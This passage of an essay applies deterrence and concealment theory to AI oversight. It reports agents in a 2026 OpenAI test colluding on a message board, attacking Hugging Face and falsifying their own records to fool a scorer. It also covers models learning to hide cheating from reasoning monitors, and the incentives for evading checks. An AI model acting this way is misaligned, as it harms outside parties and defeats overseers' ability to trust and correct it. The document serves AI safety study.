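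Offenders can also hide the proceeds. Langlais (2007), in *Too much or not enough crimes?*, studies criminals who protect their illegal gains in case the police arrest them. If they succeed, they keep the gains even if they are caught, and an overseer that can impose only a small penalty loses most of its power to deter.

The effort of hiding a violation works like an additional penalty, as Sanchirico points out, and for people it can be considerable. A good liar has to check the story against everything an investigator might check, and a company that routinely destroys documents has to make its employees comply. An AI agent that could quickly produce a consistent false account would need much less effort, so this part of the deterrent may be weaker for AI systems than for people.

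Concealment also makes enforcement figures hard to interpret. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) models offenders' efforts to hide and the authorities' efforts to catch them as reinforcing each other, and finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crime. If a monitor flags fewer violations after a developer tightens oversight, the agents may be committing fewer violations or hiding more of them.

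### Why a cap can make the cover-up free

Punishing the cover-up as well as the offense gives the offender a reason to hide the cover-up too. Sanchirico's examples include the rapper Lil' Kim, who lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then lied again at her perjury trial to hide the first lie.

Raising the penalty for cover-ups can encourage them. In another of Sanchirico's examples, the fine for any cover-up rises from $400,000 to $1 million. Spending another $1,000 to hide the first cover-up makes a fine for it 2 percentage points less likely, but makes a fine for the extra hiding 1 point more likely. The net reduction of 1 point saves an expected $4,000 under the old fine and $10,000 under the new one.

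Penalties would discourage every layer of concealment only if each layer carried a larger penalty than the one before. Sanchirico doubts that courts could set such penalties, because they would have to distinguish a cover-up from the cover-up of that cover-up. An overseer cannot set them if the penalty for the original offense is already at the maximum.

A larger penalty for a worse offense gives someone who has already broken a rule a reason not to go further. This is called marginal deterrence. If every offense carries the maximum penalty, that reason weakens, and it disappears for someone who is already certain to receive the maximum.

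Suppose an AI system has broken a rule and faces deletion if the overseer finds out. A cover-up would make discovery of the original offense 20 percentage points less likely. The overseer has a separate 30 percent chance of discovering the cover-up, and would delete the system for that too.

| Chance of deletion without a cover-up | Chance of deletion with a cover-up | Expected penalty with a cover-up if penalties could add up |
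|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 0.40*S* |
| 60% | 58% | 0.70*S* |
| 90% | 79% | 1.00*S* |
| 100% | 86% | 1.10*S* |

The overseer can delete the system only once, so the cover-up benefits the system in every row except the first. The benefit is greatest when the system would otherwise certainly be deleted. If the overseer could impose two full penalties, the cover-up would never benefit the system.

By the same reasoning, a system that expects deletion for a small fraud risks nothing more by attempting a large one. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) argue that severity can also backfire by leading criminals to invest more in avoiding detection, which lowers their risk and so changes how serious a crime they commit. In their model of price-fixing cartels, a higher fine can raise the overcharge to customers, but only when a leniency program is in force.

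An overseer can restore some marginal deterrence by reserving the maximum penalty for cover-ups and serious offenses. But by the odds rule, it then has to detect ordinary offenses more reliably.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents tried hard to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at the company, report that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

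Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had accidentally included software that nobody could break into in the required way. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from a published paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of each agent's work and disqualify any answer obtained in the wrong way.

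Agents that had seen such an answer called themselves "poisoned". They believed the scorer would find where the answer first appeared in their records, so even a legitimate-looking solution later would not protect them.

The agents therefore put most of their effort into deceiving the scorer. They looked for ways to make their answers appear legitimate and to remove the evidence that they had seen them earlier. This search led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

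Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage that could expose them, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how agents had obtained their answers. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) quotes the company's report, which concluded that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

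A disqualified agent would have lost its passing score and nothing else. In this report's terms, *S* was close to zero and *g* was the value of a pass, so the motive to hide came almost entirely from *g*. Some agents also applied the logic of marginal deterrence to one another. Recruiters looked for agents to run experiments that could wreck those agents' own tasks, and one recruiter argued that a poisoned agent faced "NO scoring value loss".

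Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack not only out of fear of the scorer but also because they were inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical. In the cases the investigators saw, agents who reasoned about altering their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

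### How belief in a check can lead to an attack

Graber's model starts with an agent that already has an illegitimate answer and must decide whether to attack. Write π for the probability, in the agent's view, that the scorer checks how it got the answer. If the agent does nothing, it expects to pass with probability 1 − π. A successful attack would let it fix its record and pass for certain, a gain of π. If someone catches it attacking, it scores zero and loses the 1 − π it still had. Attacking is worthwhile at a given moment only if

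π(ψ + ε*aM*) > (1 − π)η.

The other terms are:

- η, the rate at which the agent thinks attackers get caught
- ψ, the rate at which a single attacker can fix its own record
- *a*, how much each attacker speeds up the discovery of a fix that works for everyone
- ε, how much weight the agent gives to the benefit for the whole group
- *M*, the share of the agents that are on the message board, which peaked at 572 of 1,206

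With *M* at its peak, rearranging gives a threshold:

π** = η/(η + ψ + ε*aM*).

An agent attacks only if its belief in the check exceeds π**. If we leave out the benefit to the group, this threshold is 50 percent for an agent that thinks attackers fix their records as often as they get caught. It rises to 90 percent if the agent thinks they get caught nine times as often as they fix their records, and falls to 9 percent if it thinks they fix their records ten times as often as they get caught.

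The inequality resembles the odds rule, but it includes two kinds of detection with opposite effects. An attack is more attractive when the agent expects the scorer to detect cheating, and less attractive when it expects someone to detect the attack itself. An agent that is almost sure the scorer will detect its cheating has little to lose by attacking, like the system in the table that expects deletion anyway. Graber concludes that a more credible check creates a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence it relies on.

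The formula doesn't include what the scorer actually did. The agents would have had the same reason to attack if OpenAI had switched the check on. They would have had no reason to attack if OpenAI had convinced them that there was no check, but then the test could no longer have detected cheating.

Graber acknowledges the model's failures. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs or the risk they perceived, so the true threshold is unknown. The basic version has five adjustable parameters, yet it fit the growth of the attack worse than a three-parameter S-curve with no theory behind it. It predicted 309 new attackers in the busiest hour, but there were 100. It also could not reproduce a 32-hour stretch when the share of agents on the board who were attacking held steady at about 22 percent.

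Later versions did better because they took as given six discoveries that the agents made during the episode, and let agents differ widely in how strongly they believed in the check. One of these versions matched five of the six features that Graber tested. It missed the other because 83 percent of its agents attacked late in the episode, instead of 92 percent. The agents in that version do not influence one another, although Graber had set out to model their interaction. It also cannot explain the discoveries, which came from a handful of coordinating agents.

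The threshold remains in every version because every version assumes that agents attack to fix their records. The evidence for this is fairly good but indirect. Investigators classified 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but Graber acknowledges that information about a scorer is not the same as a way to defeat it.

### When training penalizes what a model reveals

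The agents at OpenAI made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents who wanted to alter the record of their actions seemed uninterested in altering their written thoughts, even though a scorer with full access would have seen those too. The unaltered thoughts made it possible to reconstruct the agents' motives afterwards. METR judged that monitors are much harder to defeat when they can read a model's planning.

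Training can destroy this advantage. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Light pressure helped, but under heavier pressure the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention.

Training can produce concealment even if the model has no intent to hide anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful honest attempt or an unflagged cheat earns 1 point, and anything else earns nothing. The monitor flags 80 percent of cheats that the model mentions in its reasoning and 10 percent of those it does not. Open cheating then earns 0.2 points on average, and silent cheating earns 0.9. If honest work succeeds 95 percent of the time, training favors honest work. If it succeeds only 30 percent of the time, training favors silent cheating. Open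 cheating becomes rarer in both cases, so the monitor might flag fewer cheats either way.

In *Deviant Machines*, the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare such results with restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of arrest by changing how they offend. They present this only as an analogy. A burglar changes methods to avoid arrest, but training can make a model's reasoning less revealing without the model intending to avoid detection.

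Instructions can produce a similar effect without any training. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) used prompts to pressure models into disguising their reasoning while they pursued a hidden harmful task. Monitors that read the reasoning worked well without this pressure, but under strong pressure some models completed the task undetected. The models disguised their internal reasoning less than the reasoning in their answers, which suggests that overseers learn more from the internal reasoning.

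### How overseers can make hiding less worthwhile

Sanchirico would rather make hiding less effective than punish it more. If each hour of hiding gives offenders less protection, they have less reason to hide, and they face no new penalty to avoid. Making detection harder to avoid is not enough alone, because offenders may respond by trying harder. In one of Sanchirico's examples, employees secretly keep copies of incriminating documents to trade for leniency, so their employer gains little by shredding the originals.

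That example relies on conspirators betraying one another, which AI agents may be less inclined to do. At OpenAI, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. A safer equivalent is a record stored where no agent can alter it.

In Graber's model, such a record makes both ψ and *a* zero, which raises the threshold to 100 percent. If attacking carries some risk, no agent that is less than certain then attacks. Graber admits that this is close to true by definition, because the model gives agents no other reason to attack.

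Keeping the record out of reach is difficult. Each of the six discoveries during the incident let attackers do more. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable within six months.

An overseer can also try to detect the tampering, which raises η. Graber suggests decoys, such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use and that alerts the overseer when an agent tries it. Decoys keep the test credible, unlike an announcement that there is no check. But the alerts have to lead to action, and agents have to know that they do. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19, a week after activity on the message board had wound down. The model does not include learning, and Graber notes that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk.

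Telling agents how an overseer caught them may be a mistake. Graber cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which research agents that received feedback on a detected cheat evaded the next review more often. Similarly, in Jin and colleagues' model, the firms that redesign their violations do so in response to what the regulator has recognized.

None of these measures gives an agent with an impossible task an honest alternative. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "sanctioned exits", permitted ways out for an agent that cannot reach its goal legitimately. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, cheating stopped once the instructions gave the specification priority over a faulty test and allowed agents to report the conflict. An exit could also help an agent that has already broken a rule. A poisoned agent that is 90 percent sure of disqualification expects only a tenth of a passing score if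 it stays quiet. Partial credit worth more than that would make an honest report the better choice, and would give the agent something to lose by attacking.

Robert Innes made a similar proposal for human offenders, which Sanchirico discusses. Offenders who confess would face a slightly lower penalty than they could otherwise expect, so they would confess and have no need to hide. Sanchirico objects that offenders differ in how well they can hide, so a discount large enough to make the best concealers confess would be too generous to the rest. Offenders might also confess to small violations to distract from large ones. That would explain why companies that used a self-reporting program at the US Environmental Protection Agency mostly disclosed minor violations.

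Exits for AI agents could have the same weaknesses. If agents were rewarded nearly as much for reporting that a task is impossible as for solving it, they might give up on hard tasks they could have solved. The overseer would have to check a sample of the reports, though checking a claim made openly is easier than finding an act someone has tried to hide.

To keep a model's reasoning informative, a developer can use a monitor to find problems but keep its verdicts out of the training score. Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning, even though this means giving up a quick way to reduce visible cheating. The monitor's verdicts can still gradually influence training. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until the monitor stops raising flags, it may select a model that hides its cheating, much as a direct penalty would. A second monitor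 that plays no part in those decisions could help reveal whether the cheating has stopped.
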